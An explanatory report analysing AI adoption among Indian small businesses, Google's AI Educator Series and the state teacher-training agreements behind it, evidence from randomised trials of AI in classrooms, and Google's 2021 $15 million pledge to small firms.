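Only 39.4% of India's unincorporated enterprises used the internet for business in 2025, so figures of 66% or 71% for AI use can't be right for small businesses as a whole. Unless internet use has risen sharply since then, the share of India's small businesses using AI is probably well under 40%.

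The surveys agree more closely on how shallow the use is. In the industry study, the most common use was business communication (34.9%), followed by content creation (22.3%) and training (18.9%). Only 21% of the firms ran their operations on integrated or customised business software, Business Standard reported. So even in a group keen enough to volunteer, many owners use AI to write messages but keep their accounts and stock lists where the AI can't access them.

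Few Indian firms pay for AI. In the World Bank's survey, 3.5% of firms in India had bought AI software or a subscription, compared with 23.1% in the United States, Basu reports. Among firms that use AI, about one in seven in India had paid for it, and more than half in the United States. Free tools may be good enough for writing messages, but the low share of buyers suggests that even a ₹500-a-month product would have trouble finding customers among firms smaller than those surveyed.

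Google ran its own survey of 3,249 MSMEs with the India SME Forum, an association of small firms. Their report put the potential value of AI to the sector at over $490 billion and said it could raise profitability by 30–35%, according to Outlook Business' *AI Could Add Over $490 Bn to India's MSMEs; Here's How*. The $490 billion figure, an estimate of what AI could do if adoption went well, also appears in the World Economic Forum's *Transforming Small Businesses* (2025), so it probably didn't come from Google's survey. Nearly 60% of the firms in Google's report had seen double-digit revenue growth after adopting digital tools, but growing firms are also more likely to buy such tools.

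### What money for tools can fix

Cost is the simplest barrier for a grant to remove. The/Nudge could offer a tool free until the grant runs out, though few owners are likely to pay for it afterwards. Owners would also still have to pay for a phone and a data plan.

Poor connections are harder to fix, because spending on software doesn't improve mobile coverage. They were the most common difficulty among the women in Saath's study, affecting 45.3% of them. Developers can at least make an app that uses little data and saves its work when the signal drops, or offer the service through an ordinary phone call.

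Money for AI tools could do a lot of good if it were spent on language. Large companies have already covered the main Indian languages, and Meta says its WhatsApp agent works in all of the country's native ones. But a company selling to the whole country has less reason to work on a small dialect. A nonprofit is well placed to pay for the duller work that remains, which is recording how traders in a particular district talk about cloth, credit or crop prices and checking whether the tool understands them.

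Teaching skills costs more per person because it usually requires human trainers. Saath's trainers kept helping after the course, and 64% of the women in the study had turned to them for support. Many also wanted one-to-one mentoring. Microsoft is trying a more intensive approach with Samhita-CGF, an Indian partner organisation, in a 60-day programme to help 3,000 MSMEs adopt AI, according to Business Today's *Microsoft to help 3,000 Indian MSMEs adopt AI in 60 days* (2026). Reaching 1% of the registered businesses would take more than 300 programmes of that size. Developers can reduce the need for training by making tools that work without carefully worded instructions, but owners would still need to learn which advice to ignore.

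When the women in Saath's study wanted to check an AI answer, 52% relied on their own judgement, which works much better for a sari description than for a tax rule. TechnoServe, a nonprofit that supports small firms in poorer countries, says it is "very cautious about using AI to advise small business owners directly". Some of the $15 million could pay for testing tools on real questions from Indian owners and publishing the error rates, which would help owners decide whether to trust a tool better than a company's success stories do.

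Missing records are the hardest barrier to overcome, because bookkeeping, loan applications and forecasting all depend on them. Saath Charitable Trust notes that most informal micro-enterprises have no accurate data about their own business. A tool could build up records gradually while doing something the owner already wants, such as sending bills or reminding customers to pay. But better software won't change the minds of some owners, who prefer to keep their sales off the books out of habit or fear of tax.

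Records can already be very useful to owners who do want a loan. Public-sector banks approved more than 396,000 MSME loan applications through their digital assessment system between April and December 2025, totalling over ₹52,300 crore, according to the Press Information Bureau. The average was about ₹13 lakh, or 13 times what Villi, the basket maker in Nagaland, borrowed. A tool that helped smaller borrowers produce data the banks will accept might do more for them than a chatbot that gives business advice, but the banks would have to be willing to make such small loans.

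## How does Google's AI training for teachers work, and where in India is it offered?

The Google AI Educator Series is a set of free lessons on using Gemini for teaching and paperwork. A lesson takes 10 to 15 minutes for school teachers and 30 to 45 for college teachers, according to Google's course page for India, *The AI skills you need, delivered the way you need them*. Each lesson ends with a short quiz and a digital badge. The lessons don't build on one another, so a teacher can take them in any order or stop after one.

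Google first offered the series in the United States. It added India in 2026 and Australia in November, and the Australian lessons last 15 to 30 minutes, according to Harte's *Australian teachers lead the way* (2026). By August, other technology companies were also giving American teachers free AI training, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Google, tech giants offer free AI training for teachers* (2026).

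Google plans to keep adding lessons. In September, *Start the year AI-ready with the Google AI Educator Series* (Magiera, 2026) previewed the next sessions for the new school year. The course needs frequent updates because it covers particular products. For example, the Indian course page mentions NotebookLM, a tool that answers questions about documents the user uploads, while Harte refers to "Gemini Notebook", apparently the same product under a new name.

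### What the lessons cover

Google sorts the lessons into three categories, with different content for schools and colleges.

| Category | School teachers | College teachers |
|---|---|---|
| Foundational Understanding | An introduction to AI, centred on Gemini | An introduction to AI, centred on Gemini |
| Pedagogical Applications | Using Gemini on common classroom problems, by subject and level | Using Gemini for teaching, planning and assessment |
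| Administrative Applications | Contact with families, feedback and assessment, professional growth | Saving time on routine tasks |

For school teachers, Google classes feedback and assessment as administrative work, along with writing to parents. This is odd because marking, though tedious, is also how teachers find out what their students have misunderstood. A teacher who hands all of it to Gemini may not notice that half the class has misunderstood fractions.

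The college lessons also cover "agentic workflows", or the use of AI agents. A lecturer might have an agent collect assignments, sort them by topic and draft a reminder to students who haven't submitted theirs.

Teachers can study alone on Google's online learning site or in a group led by a facilitator using Google's guide. Google is also holding events around India to prepare people to run training in their own regions. Group sessions may suit schools with poor connections, since the whole group can share one working device. A facilitator can also answer questions that a recorded lesson doesn't cover, such as whether the state syllabus still includes a topic.

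This is close to the cascade training that Indian states already use, and it has the same risk that content gets lost as it passes from one level to the next. The written guide and the common quiz should limit the loss, but they won't help much if a teacher asks why Gemini gave a strange answer and the facilitator has used the tool only a few times.

Google says the series aligns with the National Education Policy 2020, which calls for 50 hours of teacher training a year. Filling those hours would take 200 lessons of 15 minutes, so the series can be only a small part of a teacher's yearly training. States and school boards decide whether the badges count towards the 50 hours.

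### One lesson, worked through

A typical school lesson teaches one classroom use of Gemini and gives the teacher some practice with it. In a hypothetical example, a science teacher at a Marathi-language government school has a class of 45 pupils. Some can't follow the textbook yet, and others finish every exercise early. The teacher picks a lesson on writing practice questions at several levels of difficulty.

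The lesson opens with a short demonstration. The demonstrator types "write questions on photosynthesis" into Gemini and gets a list that would suit a college student, then tries again with the pupils' age, the language, the chapter and the number of questions wanted at each of three levels. The second list is much more useful, and the teacher can see which details improved it.

The teacher opens Gemini on a phone and writes a similar request for next week's class. Within seconds, Gemini produces nine questions with answers. The teacher asks for examples that use local crops, and Gemini rewrites the questions.

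The teacher then checks the questions and drops one that is correct but covers chemistry the pupils won't study for several years. Another uses a Marathi term for chlorophyll that differs from the one in the state textbook, which would confuse the weakest readers most, so the teacher corrects it.

The teacher takes a quiz on which of two requests would produce better questions for a given class, and on what to do before handing the questions out. The teacher answers correctly and gets the badge.

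Checking nine questions at half a minute each takes four and a half minutes, nearly a third of a 15-minute lesson. Checking is also the easiest part to cut when time is short. A multiple-choice quiz can show that the teacher knows answers need checking, but it is a poor test of whether they would have spotted the wrong term.

Google wants teachers to get back "valuable hours every week" (Khosla, 2026, *Empowering teachers to unlock their creativity*). The time saved depends on the task. If writing nine questions by hand takes 30 minutes, and using Gemini and checking the result takes 10, the teacher saves 20 minutes and would need six such uses a week to save two hours.

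### Errors, bias, privacy and cheating

Google says the series teaches "core AI concepts, critical thinking skills, and responsible use". The Indian course page doesn't list a lesson on errors, bias or pupils' privacy, or include details of what teachers will learn about them. Individual lessons may well cover these subjects, but a state official considering the series would have to open the lessons to find out.

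Of the three, errors are the easiest to cover in short lessons, because each lesson can include a flawed answer for the teacher to correct. Teachers who know the subject will catch many mistakes. The risk is greater for those who have to teach outside their subject, which is common in small schools, and who may use Gemini for that reason.

Bias is harder to notice in a single answer. If a teacher asks for ten word problems and every engineer in them is a man, none of the problems is wrong on its own. Bias does more direct harm in marking, where a model might take marks off a pupil's English for "do the needful", a phrase that is ordinary in India but sounds dated in Britain. A useful lesson on bias would have teachers compare many answers, which is difficult in 15 minutes.

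A teacher can create a privacy problem while doing something sensible, such as pasting every pupil's name, marks and family circumstances into an AI tool to get help with 45 end-of-term reports. India's 2023 data protection law defines a child as anyone under 18, which covers nearly every school pupil. Gemini for Education uses accounts managed by a school or education department, and Google applies stricter data rules to it than to personal accounts. But many Indian teachers have only a personal account on their own phone. The simplest rule to teach them is to leave out names and anything else that identifies a pupil.

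On cheating, Google acknowledges that it is very easy to rely on AI for quick answers, but says many students it spoke to want help understanding a subject. It points them to Guided Learning, a Gemini feature that takes a student through a problem with questions and hints. Google presents this as a middle ground between getting the answer and struggling alone.

That is a reasonable answer for students who want to learn, but a student who just wants a finished essay can switch Guided Learning off or use another chatbot. Teachers also need practical advice on setting work when every pupil with a phone can get a competent essay in seconds. They could have pupils write in class or explain their homework aloud. They should also know that software for detecting AI writing makes mistakes, so relying on it may lead them to punish an honest pupil.

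### Does it cover any other company's tools?

The course page lists only Google products: Gemini, NotebookLM, Guided Learning and LearnLM, a family of models built for learning. The badges show "AI literacy with Google tools", which is accurate but narrower than AI literacy in general.

Much of the training would still apply to other AI tools. A clear request works about as well in ChatGPT as in Gemini, and answers from both need checking. But teachers would not learn how the tools differ in price, language coverage or handling of pupils' data, which a school needs to know before choosing one. Google.org has helped pay for training that wasn't limited to Gemini, such as Saath Charitable Trust's course for women in business.

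### The launch in India

Google announced the Indian series on 19 May 2026 at the Education World Forum in London, according to The Mainstream's *Google expands AI education push across India* (2026). Its first partners were the governments of Maharashtra, Chhattisgarh and Assam, the union territory of Ladakh, and the Punjab School Education Board, according to Google's *New partnerships to support India’s educators and learners* (2026).

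Google designed the training mainly for phones, which suits a country where many teachers have no computer of their own. It promised versions in Assamese, Hindi, Marathi, Odia, Punjabi and Telugu within the first year. Telugu is the main language of Andhra Pradesh and Telangana, and Odia is the main language of Odisha. None of these states was among the first partners, but Google was looking for more states to join and may have chosen the languages with them in mind. The list did not include Bengali or Tamil, which each have tens of millions of speakers.

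NDTV (2026) called the training a "nationwide initiative", but Google said it would start with pilots in selected states. The lessons weren't ready in May. On the course page, Google said the first set would come out later in 2026 and invited teachers to register their interest.

### Maharashtra's 400,000 teachers

Maharashtra made the largest commitment with a published number of teachers. On 19 June, its School Education Department signed a letter of intent with Google. More than 4 lakh (400,000) teachers in government and aided schools are to take the training over 18 months, according to Free Press Journal's *Maharashtra Signs Pact With Google To Train Over 4 Lakh Teachers* (2026). Careers360's *Maharashtra signs agreement with Google to train over 4 lakh teachers* (2026) also calls the document a memorandum of understanding. Letters of intent and memoranda of understanding are usually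 not binding.

The target is about 22,200 teachers a month, or 730 per calendar day. If the 18 months began with the signing, they end in December 2027.

The state plans to reach that number through master trainers, who will take the training and then teach others. With 500 master trainers, for example, each would have to train 800 teachers, or 20 groups of 40. That is little more than one group a month, so the target looks achievable if the department organises the training well. A slow start would make it harder. If choosing and preparing the master trainers took four months, the state would have to train about 28,600 teachers a month for the remaining 14 months.

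Free Press Journal doesn't report a minimum number of lessons a teacher must complete to count as trained. The department could announce 4 lakh trained teachers whether each took one 15-minute lesson or ten, though the total training across the state would be 100,000 hours in the first case and a million in the second.

Dadaji Bhuse, the state's school education minister, said the programme would put no financial burden on the state because Google is providing the training free. That doesn't account for the teachers' time, which would total 1.2 million hours if each of the 400,000 attended a three-hour workshop. Those hours would come either from the working day, which the state pays for, or from the teachers' evenings.

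Officials told Free Press Journal that, besides lessons, the agreement would give teachers "secure digital identities" and promote the use of Google's AI tools in education. The identities may be accounts that the department manages, which would help with the privacy problem of personal accounts. Bhuse said the state would supervise the whole programme and had taken steps to protect teachers' digital security, but he gave no details about pupils' data.

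The materials will be in Marathi, Hindi and English. The target excludes teachers in private schools without state aid, but they can take the free lessons on their own.

### Teachers' Day and Bihar

Khosla announced that Google held online and in-person training sessions across India during the week of Teachers' Day, 5 September. Google had asked teachers beforehand what they wanted from AI, and a majority said they most wanted to learn new, creative ways to teach. They also worried that technology could weaken their connection with pupils and colleagues. Khosla doesn't say how many teachers Google asked or how it chose them, so these answers may not represent Indian teachers overall.

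On Teachers' Day, Bihar's chief minister, Samrat Choudhary, said the state had finalised a memorandum of understanding with Google to train teachers in AI tools, according to ThePrint's *Bihar govt finalises MoU with Google to train teachers in AI tools* (2026). He also said "we are entering into" the agreement, so the two sides may not have signed it yet. He did not say how many teachers would be trained or by when, which makes Bihar's plan much harder to check than Maharashtra's.

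Choudhary said Bihar would develop AI with Microsoft, Google and Sarvam AI, an Indian company that builds models for Indian languages. Teachers there may therefore see tools other than Gemini, though probably not in Google's lessons.

### What the October expansion added

In October, Nayak named Bihar, Madhya Pradesh and Sikkim, which bring the series to at least seven of India's 28 states and one of its eight union territories. Bihar's inclusion was already known from Choudhary's speech.

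Nayak also named as a partner the Ministry of Skill Development, which oversees India's industrial training institutes, where students learn trades such as welding and electrical work. The ministry has no authority over ordinary schools, so this partnership will probably reach vocational instructors more than schoolteachers. Lessons built around school subjects would need a good deal of adapting for the instructors.

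Google planned to offer the new self-paced course in six Indian languages, presumably the same six as in May. If so, it added no new languages in October. Hindi covers most needs in Bihar and Madhya Pradesh. In Sikkim, Nepali is the most widely spoken language, but schools teach mainly in English, so the English version may be enough.

The English-only start matters more in Maharashtra because the Marathi version, even if it arrived on time, came more than four months into the state's 18-month programme. Until then, teachers who weren't comfortable in English could attend a session in their own language if someone ran one nearby, but they couldn't work through the new course alone.

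At Maharashtra's rate of 22,200 teachers a month, it would take more than 38 years to train all 10.27 million schoolteachers in India. To cover most of them within a few years, Google would need about ten programmes of Maharashtra's size running at once.

### UNICEF, Digital Promise and ATL Saathi

In May, alongside the Indian series, Google announced a three-year partnership with UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, covering India, Brazil, Pakistan and Kenya. It mainly aims to improve reading and arithmetic, train teachers and make school systems more reliable. UNICEF will work with local communities on solutions such as training teachers to use Gemini and NotebookLM. In India, children may also use ReadAlong, a Google app that helps them read fluently through guided practice. Google.org is providing money, and Google is adding technical support and better access to its tools. Google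 didn't publish how much money is involved or India's share.

UNICEF will compile, and may publish, a yearly report on the project's progress in each country. That is more than Google has promised for the Educator Series itself. But UNICEF helps run the project and Google.org funds it, so an outside evaluation would be more convincing.

Johnson says the $4 million Google.org committed to Digital Promise in September supports the Educator Series for school teachers and college faculty. Digital Promise had already worked with Google on a framework for evaluating AI tools in education, which drew on more than 50 independent experts. The organization knows the subject well, but it is no longer a neutral judge of the series because it took the grant.

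ATL Saathi is an assistant rather than a course. It helps teachers in the Atal Tinkering Labs deliver the labs' curriculum and choose hands-on experiments, according to Google's *Deepening our commitment to India’s AI ambition* (2026). For example, a teacher with no engineering background could ask it for a sensor project that fits a 40-minute class. It is a web application for desktop computers, so, unlike the Educator Series, it doesn't suit a teacher who has only a phone.

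In July, Google said it would bring ATL Saathi to 100 schools in 2026 and eventually to 10,000. The 100 labs in the October announcement are probably the same 100. At 100 schools a year, reaching 10,000 would take 100 years, so the rollout will have to be much faster after this first group.

### How many teachers have taken the course?

Google doesn't appear to have published how many Indian teachers have enrolled in the Educator Series, finished a lesson or earned a badge. Maharashtra's figure of 4 lakh is a target, and there seems to be no public count of progress towards it.

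Google does release such figures for some other courses. In July, it reported more than 38,000 enrolments worldwide in AI Research Foundations, a free 56-hour course on building language models. Enrolment figures make a course look more successful than completion figures would, because many people who sign up for free online courses never finish them.

A badge count alone also wouldn't show how many teachers took the training or how much each completed. If Google announced 100,000 badges, that could mean 100,000 teachers who each took one 15-minute lesson, or 10,000 who each took ten lessons totaling two and a half hours. Reporting the number of individual teachers and how many lessons each finished would resolve this. Google awards the badges, so it should already have most of the data.

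## Does AI training for teachers improve teaching or learning?

No evaluation of the Google AI Educator Series seems to exist. Google aligns the lessons with the standards of ISTE+ASCD, an American association for educators, but a course can meet these standards without changing how anyone teaches. The case for the training therefore depends on teachers finishing a lesson, starting to use Gemini at work, and saving time or teaching better with it, and on pupils learning more as a result.

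Teachers can drop out at each step. Suppose half of those who earn a badge try Gemini for a real class, a fifth of these still use it a term later, and their pupils gain 0.2 standard deviations (SD). The average gain for the pupils of all the trained teachers is then:

0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.02 SD

That would lift a pupil from the 50th percentile, the middle of the group, to about the 51st. The figures are invented, but researchers have studied most of these steps with other tools.

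### Do teachers use the tools after training?

The closest Indian evidence comes from government schools in Karnataka. *Shiksha Copilot* (Dennison, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2025) reports on 1,043 teachers there who had access to an AI lesson planner between December 2024 and March 2025. Four mentors, each responsible for about 250 teachers, gave them three hours of training and then kept in touch through a WhatsApp group, phone calls and school visits.

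That is far more help than a 15-minute online lesson offers. But the researchers examined only 5,544 lesson plans teachers had made with the tool, or about five per teacher over the whole pilot. One plan can cover more than one lesson, but teachers probably did most of their teaching in those months without the tool. At Karnataka's ratio, Maharashtra would need 1,600 mentors for its 400,000 teachers.

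A trial at the University of Maryland came closer to self-paced training. In autumn 2025, Liu, Sweet and colleagues gave some instructors an AI study assistant for their course websites (*The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*). The instructors also got setup instructions, how-to articles and videos, and a weekly email about how much their students were using it, according to Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*. The assistant answered questions directly by default, but instructors could switch it to a tutor mode that guides students towards the answer. Only two instructors had tutor mode on at the end of the term. Some of the others may have preferred direct answers, but it seems more likely that most gave the setting little thought.

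Teachers also need time to use what they have learned. In *Teaching Teachers To Use Computer Assisted Learning*, Oreopoulos studied an American programme that trained teachers to run practice sessions on Khan Academy, a free nonprofit site for lessons and exercises. Scores rose in elementary schools but stayed flat or fell in middle schools. The main difference seems to have been that middle schools had less practice time. Oreopoulos concluded that the programme needs at least an hour of practice a week, which even a well-trained teacher may be unable to find.

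*How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains*, by Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal, studied 83 residential government middle schools in Uttar Pradesh, India. All the schools had access to Khan Academy, and the researchers tested whether more support inside the school would lead to more and better use. They found large gains in learning. They also describe obstacles that schools face with such software, including technical problems, crowded timetables and doubts about whether it works. A short online lesson can help with the technical problems but can't do much about crowded timetables.

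These studies suggest that brief training can get teachers started, but regular use depends more on whether someone comes back to help. Nothing published about Maharashtra's plan explains what its master trainers will do after the sessions end.

### Does AI save teachers time or improve their lessons?

Italian teachers told Google that, by their own estimate, they had cut their time on administrative tasks by 70%, according to Google's *Measuring the impact of AI on teaching and learning*. They said they used the time saved to mentor and support individual students. Google published these estimates in the same post that announced the launch of the Indian series.

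In the Karnataka pilot, teachers reported spending less time on lesson planning and feeling less stress. There was no comparison group, and only 406 teachers (39%) completed both the before and after surveys. The nonprofit running the pilot had given extra AI features to 146 teachers, chosen partly by how much they used the tool. These teachers made up 14% of all participants but 24% of those in the survey results. Heavy users were therefore overrepresented, and the average time saved across all teachers was probably lower than in the survey results.

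Some of the saving came from paperwork. Schools and education officials require written lesson plans as proof of preparation, and teachers used the AI's plans to meet that requirement as well as to teach. This eases teachers' workload, but a plan written for an inspector may have no effect on the lesson. Dennison and colleagues found a shift towards teaching through activities, though staff shortages and administrative duties limited it. They did not measure whether pupils learned more.

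The lesson plans were mostly good, at least in English. Experienced teachers and student teachers, called curators, checked the AI's drafts before other teachers saw them. They rated 96.13% of 7,744 sections suitable for class, 3.53% in need of small changes and 0.34% unusable. Each plan had about eight sections, so if the problems were spread at random, roughly one plan in four would have had at least one section to fix.

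The curators had more trouble with the learning objectives, the list of what pupils should know by the end of a lesson. For a lesson on the reflection of light, the AI listed basic definitions but left out image formation and types of mirror. A busy teacher could easily miss a gap like this, because everything on the page is correct.

A trial in Turkey gives the most direct evidence on what happens to pupils when their teachers use AI. In *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*, Sungu, Lira and Duckworth gave randomly chosen teachers at a chain of private schools an AI assistant that ran on ChatGPT and followed the national curriculum. The trial covered 193 teachers and more than 2,800 pupils over 10 weeks in spring 2025, according to Barshay's *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price* (2026). The teachers mostly used the assistant to write lecture notes, assignments and exams,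 much the same tasks that Google's lessons encourage.

Pupils' motivation fell by 0.11 SD, and they rated the classes as less enjoyable, interesting and important. Their average results in external exams did not change, but among teachers whose pupils already had lower marks, achievement and confidence fell.

Sungu suspects that stronger teachers treat the AI's work as a first draft, while weaker ones use it unchanged. The researchers did not watch lessons or read the AI-written materials, so this is a guess. Teachers in the comparison group could use other AI tools, so the trial compared one particular assistant with whatever teachers chose for themselves. The drop in motivation was modest, but the result still casts doubt on the idea that faster preparation automatically leads to better lessons. In *Efficient ≠ Good*, Kirschner concludes from the trial that "saving teacher time isn't the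 same as improving student learning."

In the *Tutor CoPilot* (2024) trial, AI gave suggestions to human tutors while they worked with pupils. Pupils whose tutors had the AI were 4 percentage points more likely to master a session's topic, and the gain was up to 9 points for pupils of lower-rated tutors. In Turkey, by contrast, the pupils of weaker teachers lost out.

The difference may come from how the AI was used. A tutor who gets a suggestion while helping a confused child finds out at once whether it works. A teacher who generates a worksheet before class has no such check, and may not notice during the lesson that half the pupils are lost. If so, Google's lessons would do more good by teaching teachers to respond to pupils' mistakes than to produce more worksheets. Nobody has tested this directly, however, and it is much easier to help a tutor with one child than a teacher with a class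 of 45.

### What happened when pupils used AI?

Google's best result comes from a trial in Sierra Leone with 1,763 pupils in 12 junior secondary schools, described in the company's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026). The researchers randomly assigned half of the 48 maths classes to use Guided Learning, Gemini's question-and-hint mode, in half of their maths lessons for eight weeks.

Teachers stayed in charge throughout. They set the objectives, prepared opening questions for pupils to type in, and led a discussion at the end. Pupils worked in pairs, one typing and the other taking notes.

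Maths scores rose by 0.26 SD, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. That is a large effect for eight weeks, but the estimate is rough because it comes from only 48 classes (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.49). Google also equates the gain to 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress in low- and middle-income countries. That implies typical progress of only 0.15 to 0.21 SD a year, so the figure in years is high partly because pupils in these countries often learn little each year.

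Pupils who started out stronger gained more. The estimates imply a gain of about 0.06 standard deviations (SD) for a pupil who started one SD below the average, and about 0.45 SD for one who started one SD above it. This is worrying for Indian teachers who hope Gemini will help the weakest readers catch up. Google acknowledges the problem and says that better AI alone won't solve it.

Google ran this trial of its own product with Fab AI, an education technology organisation, and Google.org supported it. The result is more believable because an outside company set the tests and scored them without knowing which pupils had used Gemini.

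*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) tested Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor, for two years in 18 Tennessee middle schools. Pupils who were behind in maths already had daily catch-up sessions of 25 to 40 minutes. In randomly chosen year groups, they spent these sessions on Khan Academy exercises with Khanmigo one click away, offering hints and questions but not answers.

Scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, similar to the gain expected from Khan Academy without AI, based on earlier research. 96% of the pupils tried Khanmigo at least once, but the typical pupil sent it a message on only a third of practice days and in 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were bare answers or clicks on suggested prompts.

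In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Sal Khan, the founder of Khan Academy, emphasises a higher figure, the estimated gain of 0.14 SD for pupils who took part actively for a full year. This is a reasonable estimate for the whole programme, because the lower figures include pupils who had left the catch-up sessions, but it doesn't show that the AI tutor contributed much.

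Pupils elsewhere have also been reluctant to use AI tutors. *Access is Not Enough* (2026) reports on two American trials of an AI reading platform, in which nearly half of the children assigned to use it independently never did so, even with time set aside for it. Having a human tutor beside them raised use by a few minutes a week but did not improve their reading.

The University of Maryland trial, which covered 2,379 students and 30 instructors, had the worst result. Access to the AI assistant lowered final grades by 0.37 SD among sections of the same course and by 0.29 SD across all courses, though the second estimate is less statistically certain. Students with access also participated much less in discussions, quizzes and other activities on the course site. Liu and colleagues suggest that the assistant may have displaced this work.

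That explanation is doubtful because, as Bartanen points out, only about 15% of the students with access ever used the assistant, and around 40% of those used it just once. If the entire 0.29 SD drop came from that 15%, they would have lost about 1.9 SD on average, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to the bottom 3%. A few conversations with a chatbot are very unlikely to cause a drop that large.

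Something else must explain most of the drop. Some instructors may have changed their courses once they had the assistant. The drop could also be due to chance, since there were only 30 instructors and they may differ in how generously they mark. The trial gives good reason to doubt that offering a chatbot helps students, but it is weak evidence that using it lowers their marks by a third of a standard deviation.

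A larger university trial found the opposite. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) covered 7,200 students, mostly at American universities but also at the Indian Institute of Management Ahmedabad. Instructors designed AI aids for their own courses, such as practice tutors and role-play exercises. Scores rose by 0.26 to 0.32 standard deviations in exams where students could not use AI. The researchers attribute the gains to the instructors' knowledge of their own students.

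Those instructors got technical support, video meetings every two months, two in-person workshops, and a platform that the researchers had built with a Google team. Very few Indian schoolteachers can expect that much help.

### Why don't these trials test a short course for teachers?

To test a course, researchers would have to train some teachers and not others, then compare their pupils. None of these trials did that.

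| Trial | What the AI group had | What the comparison group had | Effect on scores or grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | Gemini in half of maths lessons | Ordinary lessons, with teachers who had taken the same training | +0.26 SD |
| Tennessee | Khan Academy with an AI tutor | The usual catch-up sessions, often with other software | +0.06 to +0.08 SD a year |
| University of Maryland | An AI assistant on the course site | The usual course | −0.37 SD within the same course |
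| 19 universities | AI aids that instructors designed | The same support for instructors, but no AI aids until a later term | +0.26 to +0.32 SD |
| Turkey | An AI assistant for teachers | Teaching as usual, with other AI tools allowed | No change on average |

The Sierra Leone trial tested Gemini rather than teacher training, though it began with a one-day course. Trainers learned the material and passed it on to teachers, much as Maharashtra plans to do. Google trained every teacher before choosing which classes would use Gemini, and many teachers had classes in both groups. The 0.26 SD is therefore what pupils gained from using Gemini when their teachers had already been trained. The trial can't show how much of that gain depended on the training, or whether a shorter course would have been enough.

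The training also lasted five to six hours, as long as 20 to 24 of Google's 15-minute lessons. Afterwards, a monitor stayed at each school to charge the devices and fix technical problems. Indian teachers who earn a badge at home get neither the longer training nor a monitor.

Maharashtra could run a proper test of the training at little extra cost. It can't train 400,000 teachers at once, so some schools will have to wait anyway. If the education department chose at random which schools went first, it could test pupils in both groups before the remaining schools started and attribute any difference to the training.

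The test would have to be large. Pupils in the same school tend to get similar scores, so the number of schools matters more than the number of pupils. With *J* schools in each group and many pupils in each school, the earlier rule of thumb for the smallest detectable effect becomes:

2.8 × √(2*ρ*/*J*)

Here *ρ* is the share of the variation in scores that lies between schools. If *ρ* is 0.2, the department would need about 310 schools in each group to detect an effect of 0.1 SD, about 1,250 to detect 0.05 SD, and more than 7,800 to detect the 0.02 SD in the invented example above. Using pupils' earlier scores would reduce these numbers.

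For less money, the department could first ask a random sample of the teachers, three months after the training, whether they had used Gemini that week and what for. If only one in twenty had, there would be little point in testing a million children.

### Objections from the classroom

#### Is it more work for teachers?

Training adds work for teachers who already have too much to do. Whether it saves them time overall depends on how long they keep using the tool. If each set of practice questions saves 20 minutes, as in the earlier example, a teacher makes up the time spent in a three-hour workshop after nine sets. Someone who prepares one set a week would come out ahead within a term, but someone who gives up after two tries would have lost more than two hours.

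AI seems most useful for reducing teachers' workload when the work is paperwork, as it was in Karnataka. A state could also save teachers time, without any training, by requiring less paperwork.

#### What about wrong answers in Indian languages?

The Karnataka pilot supports this objection. The English lesson plans needed few changes, but the Kannada translations needed extensive language edits, even though the developers had trained a translation model for school material. Kannada has tens of millions of speakers, so translations into languages with fewer speakers could well be worse. Some Kannada-medium teachers used English plans when there was no Kannada version, but that only works for teachers who read English comfortably.

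AI models have improved a great deal since early 2025, and their Kannada output has probably improved too. Teachers in the pilot also caught problems, alone or with colleagues' help, but curators had already checked the plans they were working from. A teacher who asks Gemini for a worksheet in Marathi or Assamese is the only person who checks it before the pupils see it.

States could follow the Karnataka pilot by having a small team check a shared library of AI-written lessons in each language. In the pilot, 23 curators served more than a thousand teachers, and the same library could serve many more at little extra cost. Checking the lessons centrally would probably catch more errors than telling every teacher to be careful.

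#### Will pupils lean on AI?

Pupils may well learn less with AI if they can get answers from it. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) tested this in high school maths. According to Oreopoulos and Low's summary, pupils with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but did worse in later exams without it. A version that guided pupils as a tutor would avoided the harm.

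Google can cite a trial in Sierra Leone, where pupils were mainly looking for direct answers in only 5% of conversations and Gemini gave a direct solution in only 2.1% of its messages. One of Google's own models classified the conversations and messages, so the exact percentages warrant some caution. The trial accounts also limited pupils to Guided Learning, and a teacher walked around the room, whereas a pupil doing homework on a parent's phone would have neither constraint.

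Teachers can still address this by asking pupils to attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before they see any help, as most of the instructors in the 19-university trial did. This practice is simple enough to teach in 15 minutes, so it suits a short lesson better than most topics.

#### Do schools have the devices?

The training needs little equipment, because teachers can use their own phones. In Karnataka, the developers designed their planner to work on phones and offline. This is a good answer to the objection as long as only the teacher uses AI.

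In Sierra Leone, every two pupils shared a tablet or desktop computer. To copy that, a school would need 23 devices for a class of 45, along with electricity, an internet connection and someone to maintain them. Most of the teachers Google hopes to reach will probably have one phone for a whole class. They can use Gemini to prepare lessons, as the teachers in Turkey did, but they can't repeat the Sierra Leone lessons, which produced Google's best result.

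## What does Google gain, and what became of its earlier promises to India?

Google first pledged $15 million to small Indian businesses on 17 February 2021, during the pandemic. It is still hard to find out what happened to that money.

### The $15 million of 2021

The first pledge was for credit. Google said it would "invest" the money in small and micro enterprises and was still talking to possible local partners. The money came from a $200 million investment fund, so Google may well have expected to get it back. The Weekend Leader's headline, *Google to give Rs 109 crore to support SMBs in India* (2021), made the pledge sound like a gift, much as Nayak's headline did in 2026.

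Google took nine months to announce a partner, the Small Industries Development Bank of India (SIDBI), a national bank set up by Parliament to finance small firms. The money, by then worth about ₹110 crore, was for loans of ₹25 lakh to ₹1 crore to businesses with a turnover of up to ₹5 crore, according to SIDBI (2021). Firms run by women were to get a lower interest rate. Owners could spend the loans on machinery, equipment or running costs, and makers of equipment for fighting the pandemic would also get priority, according to Google (2021). Lele's *Google to chip in Rs 110 cr for MSME lending project* described the scheme as a pilot.

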